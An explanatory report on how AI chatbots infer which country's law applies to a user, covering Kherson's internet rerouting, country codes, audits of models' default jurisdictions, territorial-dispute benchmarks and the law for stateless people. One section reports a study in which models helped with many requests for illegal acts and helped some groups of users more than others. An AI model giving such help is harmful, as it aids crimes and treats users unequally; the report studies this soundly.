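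### Kherson, 2022

In contested territory, a user's connection can move to another country's network while the user stays at home. Russian forces captured Kherson, a Ukrainian city of about 280,000 people, soon after the invasion began in February 2022. The city's internet providers kept their Ukrainian connections for about two months. Service failed in the city and the surrounding area at 16:12 UTC on 30 April. Ukraine's communications agency blamed broken fibre-optic lines and a loss of power, according to The Record's *Russia reroutes internet in occupied Ukrainian territory through Russian telcos* (2022).

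In *Rerouting of Kherson follows familiar gameplan*, Madory (2022) used internet routing data to reconstruct what happened next. The provider SkyNet, also called Khersontelecom, came back online the next day, but its traffic now ran through Miranda-Media, an operator in Russian-occupied Crimea, to Rostelecom, Russia's state telecoms company. A second provider, Brok-X, came back through the same route on 2 May. SkyNet's owner wrote on Facebook that everything had gone down and that he'd had no choice. Some residents thanked him and others accused him of using "enemy internet". By the end of 4 May, the city was back on Ukrainian links.

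The switch was also visible at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic through data centres around the world. Internet routing determines which centre answers a request. Tomé and Belson (2022), in *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine*, found that requests from Khersontelecom moved from Kyiv and Frankfurt to Moscow for about three days, then moved back. The head of Ukraine's communications agency accused the occupiers of switching the lines, called it a gross violation of international law, and appealed to the International Telecommunication Union for sanctions.

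A second outage began at 14:43 UTC on 30 May. Within a few days, every network in Kherson was either offline or using Miranda-Media. A Ukrainian official told WIRED that most operators were being forced to connect to Russian infrastructure. GigaLaw's *Russian Soldiers Use Force to Take Over, Reroute Internet Traffic in Ukraine* describes soldiers arriving at providers' offices and demanding control of their networks.

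Madory had warned that relying on a single route was fragile, and on 26 July the city lost all internet access for more than four and a half hours, as The Record's *Internet disruptions hit Kherson as Ukrainian forces advance* (2022) reported. The rerouting lasted from June to October on some networks, according to Cloudflare (2023). Ukrainian forces retook the city in November.

Madory saw a precedent in Crimea. After annexing the peninsula in 2014, Russia laid a cable across the Kerch Strait, and over the following months Crimean providers switched from their Ukrainian links to the cable. One of the first address ranges that Miranda-Media used in Crimea had served the Sochi Winter Olympics a few months earlier, and its registry record still listed its location as Sochi, Russia.

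In Kherson, the sources that feed an IP database could have pointed to different countries. SkyNet kept its network number, and rerouting traffic doesn't alter a registry record, so the registry would still have pointed to Ukraine. Timing measurements would probably have pointed to Russia, since traffic to Kyiv now took a long detour. An AI service would have assumed Ukrainian law for a Kherson resident if it used the registry, but might have assumed Russian law if it used the timing.

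The resident had not moved, and neither method resolves the legal question, which falls under the law of occupation. The route is at most evidence of who controls the cables, and even that evidence can be ambiguous. *Impact of the First Months of War on Routing and Latency* (2022) reports that networks in the Donbas were, in earlier years, at the edge of Ukraine's internet but not fully integrated into Russia's.

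### One country code per user

Software usually stores a country as a two-letter code from the ISO 3166-1 standard, such as FR for France. OpenAI's and Anthropic's location settings both use these codes, and each accepts only one.

Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008 and which Serbia doesn't recognise, has no code in the ISO standard for country codes. FishBase's *Territory Information* notes that the companion standard for provinces and regions lists it under Serbia, as RS-KM. Many organisations use XK, one of the codes that ISO leaves free for users to assign. Anthropic's service rejects any code it doesn't support, and its documentation doesn't mention XK. A developer with users in Pristina can try XK, enter RS, which labels them as being in Serbia, or leave the country out and write "Pristina" in the city field. The last option avoids taking a side, but the model then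 has to work out which law applies in Pristina. The time zone doesn't help, because Kosovo's is called Europe/Belgrade.

Taiwan has its own code in ISO 3166-1, TW, so software can distinguish it from mainland China. But the standard's name for it is "Taiwan (Province of China)", and the companion standard, ISO 3166-2, also lists it among China's provinces. An app that copies country names from ISO 3166-1 will show a user in Taipei a name that reflects Beijing's position.

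The standard time zone database records the dispute over Crimea by assigning its zone to both Russia and Ukraine, but a developer who fills in the country field for a user there has to choose one.

### Why high overall accuracy can hide a failing region

Suppose, for illustration, that a service has a million users, of whom 0.5 per cent are in a disputed region, R. Its location database correctly places 40 per cent of those users in R and places the rest elsewhere. It also wrongly places 0.1 per cent of all other users in R.

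| | Actually in R | Actually elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled R | 2,000 | 995 | 2,995 |
| Labelled elsewhere | 3,000 | 994,005 | 997,005 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 2,995 users the service labels as being in R, 2,000, or about 67 per cent, are there. The service wrongly treats the other 3,000 of R's 5,000 users, or 60 per cent, as being elsewhere.

Yet the database is right about whether someone is in R for 996,005 of the million users, or 99.6 per cent. A database that never placed anyone in R would be right for 99.5 per cent. Overall accuracy is almost useless here because nearly all users are outside R. The problem is worse for smaller regions. If R held only 0.05 per cent of users and the two error rates stayed the same, a user labelled R would be there only about 17 per cent of the time.

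The observations from Fiji follow the same pattern. Two databases placed 167 of them in the United States, which is about 0.4 per cent of all the observations Nabi and colleagues collected and too few to show up in a global average. A company that wants to know whether its service works in a contested region therefore has to measure errors for that region separately, in both directions.

### The privacy cost of better detection

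A service could reduce these errors by requiring device positioning, blocking VPNs, or combining signals until one country is clearly the most likely. All of these would give the company more information about its users' locations, which some users have good reason to hide.

Madory warned that with Kherson's traffic running through Moscow, the Russian government could monitor, intercept and block it, which put residents who resisted the occupation at grave risk. A VPN would have been a sensible precaution for them. A chatbot that worked around the VPN to find the right law would have created a record of the person's real location, which somebody could steal or a court could demand. ChatGPT does not store a precise location separately, according to OpenAI, but nearby places in its answers stay in the chat history until the user deletes them. A soldier at a checkpoint could read them on an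 unlocked phone. OpenAI may also share a general location with outside search companies, but not the IP address or account details.

Consent is limited even for ordinary lookups. Iyengar and colleagues report the view that locating people by IP address is an abuse of data used to deliver internet traffic, because users neither know of it nor agree to it. Claude's users can turn off the use of location for features such as web search, but not the coarser estimate that Anthropic uses to enforce its terms and prevent abuse.

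There are also serious reasons to locate users precisely. A service that gets the location wrong can give someone the wrong crisis line, or confident advice based on another province's law. Services already use IP location to decide which country's age restrictions apply, so an error can expose a child to material that local law restricts, or subject an adult to another country's checks. People at risk from an authority may need accurate legal information most.

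Precise positioning helps least where it is most dangerous. In Ottawa it would settle which province's law applies, but a user there could do so just as well, and at almost no risk, by typing "Ontario". In northern Cyprus, even an exact address would not settle whose law applies. The main exception is a moving front line, where a few kilometres may determine which army is in control. Precise positioning would be useful there, but disclosing the location could also get someone arrested.

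Some services collect less. DuckDuckGo's chat service, Duck.ai, passes the model the date, the user's time zone and local units of measurement. Sharing the city is optional and off by default. Even a time zone can reveal a lot, since the one named after Simferopol covers little besides Crimea. Some privacy services hide a user's IP address but publish a geofeed that preserves the general area, which is enough for most questions about national law.

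## What do models assume when the country is unstated or disputed?

If neither the user nor the software gives a model the user's location, the model can ask, cover several countries, or assume one. The country it assumes depends heavily on the language of the question. In a June 2026 audit by Wang and Suresh, about half of the answers to Chinese prompts used only Chinese rules. English prompts mostly got comparisons and generalities, but when the researchers demanded a single answer, three quarters of the replies used American rules. Language can also change which side a model takes in a territorial dispute, although newer models have been more consistent on Crimea than GPT-4 was in 2023.

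### Language as a stand-in for the country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on matters that depend on national rules, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher produced matching English and Chinese versions. They gave the prompts to four American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

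Each model answered each prompt under three conditions: with no system prompt, with a system prompt telling it to be helpful and to answer directly and concisely, and with one telling it to give only one answer, its "single best response". This produced 2,520 answers. An annotator labelled each answer with the country whose rules it used, without seeing which model had written it. An answer that mentioned the IRS counted as American even if it never named the United States.

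The table combines the figures for all seven models, leaving out the "helpful" condition.

| Condition and language | Only US rules | Only Chinese rules | Only another country's rules | Several countries compared | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| No system prompt, Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
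| One answer only, English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| One answer only, Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Without a system prompt, the models Wang and Suresh tested assumed China when asked in Chinese much more often than they assumed the United States when asked in English. When the models were told to give a single answer, the American share in English tripled to 74.5 per cent, while the Chinese share in Chinese hardly changed, at 53.3 per cent, because it was already about half. The abstract gives the two figures from the single-answer condition, which on their own make the American default look stronger.

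Without a system prompt, nearly half of the English prompts received answers that compared countries, which at least shows the reader that the rules vary. Only about one in eight Chinese prompts did. The "helpful" system prompt left the American share in English almost unchanged, at about 25 per cent, but comparisons fell from 46 to 28 per cent as general answers replaced them. A developer who asks for short, direct replies may therefore lose the comparison that would have warned users that the law may be different in their country.

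The language of the prompt affected which country's rules a model assumed far more than the developer's home country did. The effect ran in the same direction in every model under every condition, though its strength varied. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules for 25 per cent of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash for 54 per cent. None of the four American models did so for more than about 2 per cent of Chinese prompts. The Chinese models rarely assumed China for English prompts. Qwen3 8B never did, and DeepSeek-Chat did so 6.7 per cent of the time.

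A second coder relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125 (83.3 per cent). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78. This agreement is good but not perfect, and mislabelling on this scale could not produce a gap as wide as that between 51.0 and 3.6 per cent.

Wang and Suresh are cautious about the causes. English web text may mention American institutions more often than others, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer American answers. Translation may have changed the prompts slightly. Companies may also add hidden instructions, like the line about the United States that a developer found in OpenAI's web search tool. Such instructions probably don't explain the whole pattern, because three of the seven models showed it while running on the researchers' own machines.

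The prompts also still contained some clues to the country. The English versions spell "labor" the American way. One of the Chinese versions uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a review procedure in mainland Chinese law, and all the Chinese versions are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The models may have responded partly to script and vocabulary. If so, a user in Taipei who writes in traditional characters might get a different default, but the audit did not test this.

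Guessing the applicable law from a user's language is reasonable when nearly everyone who writes to the service in that language lives under the same law. Most Chinese speakers live in mainland China, but in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported access from there, so people who follow the access rules and write to ChatGPT or Claude in Chinese are somewhere else. Assuming Chinese law is wrong for these users unless they are asking about something in China, such as a flat or a relative.

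The audit has other gaps. Its prompts name only a topic, whereas a real question may include a currency or job title that reveals the country. It covers two languages, and the results may not apply to Spanish or Arabic, each of which is official in about twenty countries. No prompt involved a stateless person, a traveller or a contested territory. Wang and Suresh measured only what the models wrote, so it is unknown how many readers would have noticed when a model assumed the wrong country.

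### Do models ask which country the user means?

Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask where the user lives, but their labels don't record whether any model did. If a model compared three countries and then asked where the user lived, its answer counted only as a comparison.

Users leave out things that matter. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal chatbots, 16 undergraduates read about real civil cases for two minutes each and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as the plaintiff. Those studying law included 86.6 per cent of the details that experts considered important, and the others included 68.1 per cent, in messages of similar length. The study was small, and people remember their own disputes better than a stranger's. It also can't show how often people omit the country, because every case was Chinese.

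Two other benchmarks test whether a model notices missing facts, but they specify the applicable law, so a model could get full marks on both without asking where the user is. *GRACE* (2026) gives a model a scenario under a named Canadian statute and leaves out a fact that the statute requires, without hinting that anything is missing. *PLawBench* (2026) tests whether a model asks clarifying questions about dates, money and evidence, but its prompt assigns the model the role of a senior attorney with expert knowledge of Chinese law.

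A developer can also make the user choose the location instead of leaving the model to assume one. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user has to select a location before the software generates any further questions. This should work well for a dedicated legal service, but it would be irritating in a general chatbot, where most questions have nothing to do with law. It also doesn't show what a model does when the user gives no location.

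In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a way to score such behaviour. An assessor would record whether a response answers, narrows the question, asks for a fact, warns, declines or corrects a false premise. A good response may do several of these. For example, a model could explain the general steps for filing a claim but withhold the deadline until the user named the jurisdiction. A response that stated an unsupported deadline as settled law would score zero on this part of the test, even if it also asked a useful question.

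Taranukhin and Shwartz have so far tested whether the scheme's labels work on 18 answers they wrote themselves. They cite separate 2026 work led by Taranukhin on asking for jurisdiction. None of the other studies here measures how often a chatbot in public use asks for a missing country, or whether it asks when, and only when, the answer depends on the country.

### Why tests that fix the law in advance miss the problem

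Most legal benchmarks tell the model which law to apply, or draw all their questions from one legal system. For example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, tested 24 models on more than 4,400 questions about compliance with Chinese and European Union rules. This is a sensible way to test whether a model knows those rules, but it can't show which rules the model would apply without being told.

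Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time when it knows the user's country, and assumes the United States when it doesn't. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the users who leave out their country are in the United States, and that the correct answer is different everywhere else. Then only 38 per cent of the users who leave out their country (0.95 × 0.40) get a correct answer. The model would still score 95 per cent on a benchmark that always states the country, and so would an equally knowledgeable model that always asked for the country when it was missing.

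If a benchmark uses American law but its questions don't name the country, its results are misleading. A model that assumes the user is in the United States might score 95 per cent, while one that asks which country's law applies may score zero because the test allows only one reply. Developers who trained their models to do well on such a test would be rewarding the wrong assumption.

Checking citations doesn't solve this either. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of an answer about housing in British Columbia that cites a Californian trial court's order. The order exists, it is about housing and the answer may describe it accurately, so a citation check could miss the error unless it also covers jurisdiction.

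A better test would ask the same question several times, changing or removing only the country. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest including such variants in future benchmarks. They estimate that a first set of 250 prompts would take lawyers and other experts 125 to 250 hours, which is little work for a company that offers a chatbot worldwide.

### What changes when the user states a place

Naming the place removes the need to guess, but the model may know one place's law better than another's. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems on housing, work, family, crime and traffic from a Reddit legal advice forum. They removed everything that tied the problems to a particular country, then set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to identify and summarise a relevant law for each version. Lawyers looked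 up each law and compared it with the summary.

The error rate differed significantly between the cities, and the errors ranged from trivial to serious. In one Los Angeles answer, the model stated the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit correctly but cited the wrong subsection. In a Sydney case about a defendant who flees before trial, the model cited a provision on arrest warrants for offenders whose parole has been revoked. The models date from late 2024, and later ones probably make fewer mistakes, but it is unclear whether the gap between places has narrowed.

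Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that recurring answers were less likely to be wrong. A service could treat inconsistent answers as a warning sign, but only of gaps in the model's knowledge. A model that always assumes the user is in the United States is consistent, even though that assumption is wrong for someone in Leeds.

The 100 problems would also make a good test of which jurisdiction models assume by default. They are realistic, and removing the city would leave no obvious clue to the country.

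### Requests for illegal help in Chinese and American cases

The user's law can also affect whether a model should help at all. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested ten widely used models on 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts. They combined scenarios from Chinese and American court judgments, covering 269 types of offence, with 50 kinds of intent, such as planning the act or preparing an excuse afterwards. Another model judged the responses by fixed rules, and people checked its reliability.

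The table gives results for five of the models. The first two columns of figures show how often the model avoided helping, and the last two show how often it correctly identified the kind of legal trouble involved.

| Model | Avoided helping, Chinese cases | Avoided helping, US cases | Identified the legal risk, Chinese cases | Identified the legal risk, US cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 57% | 7% | 15% |
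| o3-mini | 60% | 71% | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 67% | 74% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 72% | 50% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 85% | 0.1% | 3% |

The Chinese and American requests come from different cases and involve different offences, so the gap for Gemini or Qwen isn't evidence of greater respect for Chinese law. The Chinese set may simply have been easier for Gemini to recognise as criminal. To isolate the effect of the law, researchers would have to send the same request, such as how to grow cannabis on a balcony, once for a place that allows it and once for a place that bans it. The benchmark also can't show how often models refuse something that is lawful where the user lives, because Wang and colleagues started from acts that courts had already dealt with as offences.

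The columns on legal risk are more useful here. Llama 3.1 avoided helping in more than four fifths of the cases and almost never identified the legal problem. A refusal that doesn't identify the problem may be correct, but it hides any mistake the model made about the country. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the problem in most of the Chinese cases and about half of the American ones.

Wang and colleagues also added details about the user. Models gave more illicit help to non-white users in the American cases and to older users in the Chinese cases. In both sets of cases, they gave more to people in lower-prestige jobs and less when the prompt mentioned a religion. Personal details that should make no legal difference can therefore change a model's response. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Curran and colleagues varied nationality, refugee status or statelessness, so neither study shows whether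 a refugee and a British citizen renting from the same London landlord would get different answers about a tenancy deposit.

### Which side models take in territorial disputes

Researchers studying places claimed by two governments have mostly tested which government a model treats as the owner, or which side it treats as justified. These experiments are only indirect evidence about applicable law, because they don't cover whose land registry or family court a resident has to deal with.

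*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) put 24 political questions to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. It asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer. All nine models sided with Greece on the Aegean islands. All but o3-mini, which stayed neutral, sided with India on Kashmir, and all but Mistral 7B sided with Ukraine on Crimea. On the Kuril Islands, seven sided with Japan, while Mistral and DeepSeek sided with Russia.

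The researchers then put translated questions to the seven models that could handle them. On seven issues between countries with different languages, they asked in both languages, and the model's stance reversed between the two in 36.7 per cent of cases. GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. Answers on Crimea were more consistent. Of these seven models, only DeepSeek changed its answer on Crimea under any of the variations, which also included reversed questions and arguments for the other side.

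O3-mini's neutrality on Kashmir disappeared under every variation the researchers tried. But many of the prompts named just two countries for the model to choose between, which discouraged a balanced reply, so the reversal rate may overstate how one-sided the models would be in an ordinary conversation.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan, asked in English and in traditional Chinese. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages. Claude Opus 4.5 passed ten in English and eight in Chinese, and DeepSeek Chat passed one in English and five in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either language, and for some questions its servers returned an error instead of an answer.

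Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the scoring reflects Taiwan's position. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, and it failed automatically if it used certain phrases associated with Beijing. Read literally, that rule fails an answer that only reports Beijing's claim in Beijing's words. Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but only 12 had different scores in the two languages. With just ten questions, only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant. The scores are stronger evidence that models differ widely than of why they differ. Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have tuned their English answers for foreign readers, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

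The developer's country seems to matter in other East Asian disputes. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that a Korean model strongly favoured Korea's claim to the Dokdo islets, which Japan also claims, while a Japanese model's answers were split. An American model and GPT-4, with no obvious stake in the dispute, both favoured Japan's claim to the Senkaku Islands.

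### BorderLines and its successors

Much of this research follows the method of *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023), which introduced BorderLines, a benchmark built from Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. It contains a question for each of 251 territories about which claimant the territory belongs to, written in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. The researchers translated a template and the place names separately to keep the wording the same across territories.

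Consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree. For Ceuta, a city on the North African coast that Spain controls and Morocco claims, one model answered "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so the model's consistency for Ceuta is 33 per cent. Consistency can be measured without a correct answer, so it also works for the 90 territories that no single country controls.

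To measure bias, Li and colleagues compared answers in the controlling country's language with answers in its rivals' languages:

bias = (agreement in the controller's language − agreement in the other claimants' languages) ÷ agreement in the other claimants' languages

GPT-4 named the country that controls the disputed territory 76.9 per cent of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2 per cent of the time in the other languages. Bias is the relative difference between these rates, about 22 per cent here, and would be zero for an unbiased model.

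On Crimea, GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, adding a note about international recognition or the illegality of the annexation. Alali and colleagues got more consistent answers from GPT-5 and most of the other models they tested, which suggests progress on this dispute, though the questions were worded differently.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 begin its answer with a few words in the claimant's language. Starting with "As a UN peacekeeper" cut the bias to about 10 per cent, while starting as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to about 34 per cent. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing nationality, but the model is playing the citizen, and the question is about territory rather than the user's legal position. The peacekeeper opening made GPT-4's two answers on Crimea agree, but on the Golan Heights, where it had previously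 answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, it now answered "Israel" in Hebrew and "Syria" in Arabic.

Later studies let the model read documents before it answers, as a chatbot with web search does. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) supplied Wikipedia passages, which made the answers more consistent when they were in several languages but increased the bias when they were in only one. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) had the model weigh conflicting passages against each other, which improved GPT-4o's scores on BorderLines questions by 15 to 20 per cent over ordinary retrieval.

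Most of the web lacks Wikipedia's neutrality policy, so *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) repeated the BorderLines test with articles from state media. Bias was largest when a question in a country's language came with articles from that country's English-language outlets. It then exceeded 100 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, meaning they named the controlling country more than twice as often in its own language as in its rivals' languages. Mixing articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia on who controls the territory.

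These models were already old when the study appeared in October 2026, and its results may not hold for newer ones. The risk it describes is still plausible for a chatbot that searches the web and favours results from the user's supposed location. If a person in Crimea has a connection that runs through Moscow, the chatbot might base its answer about Crimea on Russian news articles.

Data in the same study may help explain why language matters even without a search. In one large collection of web pages for training models, state media supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. In English, Russian state outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state outlets write that Russia annexed it. A model that learns a language largely from one government's outlets is likely to pick up that government's version of events too.

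### What counts as a correct answer

Benchmarks differ on the right answer to a question about disputed territory. BorderLines treats the country in control as the correct answer. Ko requires the model to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a general test of factual knowledge, removed a question about Loaita Cay in the South China Sea, which three governments claim. It kept one about Cape Plaka in Crimea and accepted the answer in the public database Wikidata, which is Ukraine. A model that always answered according to control would do well on BorderLines but be marked wrong on Cape Plaka. A high score shows that a model's answers match a benchmark's approach, which is little help to a resident who needs to know where to register a house.

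A direct question may also fail to reveal what a model will assume in a longer answer. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, studied communities in mainland Southeast Asia that span more than one state. Models often answered factual questions about these communities correctly but mentioned only one nation when asked to write about them more freely. Similarly, a model that can name both claimants to a territory might still advise a tenant there as though only one government existed, and a multiple-choice test of sovereignty would not detect this.

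## Which law applies to a person with no nationality?

A stateless person, like anyone else, is subject to the law of the country they are in. But many legal systems use nationality to decide which country's law governs questions of family status, such as who may marry. For those questions, the main treaty on statelessness instead applies the law of the country where the person has their home.

### The 1954 Convention, article by article

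The UN adopted the Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons in September 1954, and the convention took effect in June 1960. Article 1 defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national "under the operation of its law", so having grandparents from India doesn't make someone an Indian national if India doesn't consider them one.

The other articles use several connecting factors, as the text in UNHCR's *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* shows. (UNHCR is the UN's refugee agency, which also works on statelessness.)

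| Article | What it provides | Where the person must be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A duty to obey the country's laws | In the country, even briefly |
| 12 | The law that governs personal status | Domiciled in the country, or resident there if they have no domicile |
| 16 | Access to the courts | Anywhere for access itself; habitually resident for the same legal aid as nationals |
| 25 | Substitutes for documents that a consulate would normally supply | Residing in the country |
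| 27 | Identity papers | In the country, without a valid travel document |
| 28 | A travel document | Lawfully staying in the country |

Article 2 mostly confirms what territorial law already requires. A stateless sailor on a day's shore leave in Rotterdam would have to obey Dutch law even if the Convention didn't exist.

Article 12 matters more because it fills a gap. In Germany, whether someone is free to marry depends on the law of their country of nationality. A German registrar therefore applies Polish law to a Polish woman in Berlin, and normally asks her for a certificate from Poland stating that nothing prevents the marriage. Her stateless neighbour has no nationality, so German law governs more of her life than of the Polish woman's, including whether she is free to marry, and the registrar needs no foreign certificate.

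States can opt out of many of these articles, though not of the definition or the basic right of access to courts. Verdragenbank's *Convention relating to the status of stateless persons*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the reservations. Botswana treats the main rule of article 12 as a recommendation, and the Czech Republic issues identity papers only to stateless people with permanent residence. Germany does not apply article 27, so a model that quoted it to a stateless person in Munich would mislead them about their rights under the convention.

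Many of these rules also protect refugees. The drafters copied whole articles from the 1951 Refugee Convention, replacing "refugee" with "stateless person", according to a commentary reissued as UNHCR's *Convention relating to the status of stateless persons* (1997). Articles 2, 12, 16, 25, 27 and 28 deal with the same subjects in both treaties. But refugees have stronger rights to work, and the 1951 Convention forbids states from returning them to a place where they would face persecution. The 1954 conference left out that ban because it was already considered a generally accepted principle (United Nations, 1960). Someone who is both stateless and a refugee, like most Rohingya in Bangladesh, falls under the refugee treaty if the host country has joined it.

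The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness aims to stop people from becoming stateless, mainly by requiring states to give their nationality to children born on their territory who would otherwise have none. About 94 countries have some version of this safeguard, according to UNHCR's *Update on statelessness, including the Global Alliance* (2026), though many apply it poorly. The safeguard can give a child a nationality, but it does not change which country's law applies to the parents.

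### Countries that have not joined

By October 2025, 99 states had joined the 1954 Convention and 82 the 1961 Convention, according to the Global Alliance to End Statelessness's *One year of collective action to end statelessness*. UNHCR's *Convention Relating to the Status of Stateless Persons*, a country-by-country list from October 2024, shows that Bangladesh, Thailand, Myanmar, Malaysia, India, Japan and the United States had not joined the 1954 Convention. None of them appears among the parties in Verdragenbank's newer list either.

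Of the four countries with the largest recorded stateless populations, only Côte d'Ivoire is a party to the 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons. The other three, Bangladesh, Thailand and Myanmar, have about 2.3 million stateless people, roughly half of the world's recorded total.

In those countries a stateless person still has to obey local law and can often rely on it. Some of the countries have an equivalent of article 12 in their own statutes. Japan, for example, applies the law of a stateless person's habitual residence where it would otherwise apply the law of their nationality. Other treaties may also help, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires states to register children immediately after birth. Every UN member except the United States has joined it, although Malaysia entered a reservation to the article on registration. But these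 governments have no treaty duty to give stateless people papers or the same legal aid as citizens.

### How many people are stateless?

UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) puts the number of stateless people at 4.5 million at the end of 2025, 3 per cent more than a year earlier. About 1.8 million of them are Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar. Part of the apparent growth comes from Bangladesh registering Rohingya who arrived in earlier years.

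The true number of stateless people is probably much higher. UNHCR had data from only 100 countries. According to the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *Global Overview*, about half of countries report nothing on statelessness, including many with large stateless populations, and some others report only part of what they know. UNHCR also counts separately the 6 million Palestine refugees, many of them without a nationality, who are under the mandate of UNRWA, another UN agency.

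A smaller error inflates the count. The 4.5 million include people of "undetermined nationality", who lack proof of nationality and have links to several states, or who may have a claim to nationality elsewhere, in the view of the authorities where they live. Some of them will turn out to have a nationality.

### Having a nationality without being able to prove it

A family in the Malaysian state of Perak was stateless for decades. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that six of its members, across three generations, were Malaysian citizens. The problem began with a woman named Letchimee, whose parents were both born in Malaya before Malaysia existed. Her stepfather pawned her birth certificate when she was a child, according to The Star's *Appeals court upholds ruling granting citizenship to six stateless family members* (2025). Her brother later recovered it, but she died without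 collecting an identity card.

Without a card, Letchimee could not register her marriage to a Malaysian man. Malaysian law gives a child born outside a registered marriage the mother's status, so officials regarded her daughter Kamaladevi as stateless. Kamaladevi and her own daughter had the same problem when they tried to register their marriages. But the court found that the mothers in each generation were Malaysian and that everyone in the family should have had citizenship from birth, as Lim reported for the *Malay Mail*.

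The family probably met the definition in article 1 for as long as the authorities refused to treat them as nationals. UNHCR's 2014 handbook on protecting stateless people gives weight to both the text of nationality law and how officials apply it. A person can therefore be stateless under the Convention and later win a judgment that they were a citizen all along.

Other people can prove their nationality but can't use it, such as a dissident whose embassy refuses to renew their passport. The 1954 conference made a non-binding recommendation that states consider treating a person as stateless if they accept that person's reasons for renouncing their country's protection.

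Recognition of a Palestinian state has not settled which law applies to Palestinians. About 157 UN members now recognise Palestine, but they reportedly differ sharply in how they treat Palestinians.

That disagreement is relevant to the law on both statelessness and refugees, as the title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Recognition of Palestine, the International Law of Statelessness, and International Refugee Law* (2026) indicates.

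Whether a person is stateless or lacks valid documents affects the remedy they need, but not which country's law applies to their daily life. A stateless woman may need a route to naturalisation, a citizen without a birth certificate needs evidence of her birth and parentage, and a dissident with an expired passport may need asylum.

### Arendt's "right to have rights"

The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote of stateless people that "no law exists for them". She had fled Nazi Germany in 1933 and was stateless until she became an American citizen in 1951. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, published that year, she argued that declarations of human rights had promised rights to everyone but left states to enforce them. When European governments stripped large numbers of people of citizenship between the world wars, nobody remained to enforce the rights those people supposedly had as human beings.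 Arendt concluded that before any particular right, a person needs a "right to have rights", which means belonging to a political community that will uphold that person's rights.

Police and courts applied the law to stateless people then, as they do now, so this is wrong if taken literally. Arendt knew that, and used it in her test for whether someone is outside the law, which was to ask whether they would be better off committing a crime. The police could jail or deport a stateless man merely for being in the country, and he had no law to use against them. If he committed a small theft, he would get a lawyer, a trial and rules that the police had to follow, like any other thief.

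Jacques Rancière objected in 2004 that Arendt's reasoning makes human rights pointless, because they become either the rights of citizens, who have them already, or the rights of people who can't use them. He argued that excluded people can act on rights that exist on paper and so force others to recognise those rights. The Perak family's lawsuit is a good example, although it took lawyers and years in court.

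In 2004, Seyla Benhabib distinguished two meanings of "right" in Arendt's phrase "the right to have rights". The first is a moral claim to membership, and the second covers the legal claims members can make. She argued that law since 1945 has detached many of these legal claims from citizenship. Ayten Gündoğdu replied in 2015 that migrants' legal standing remains fragile because human rights law still leaves states wide powers to detain and deport them.

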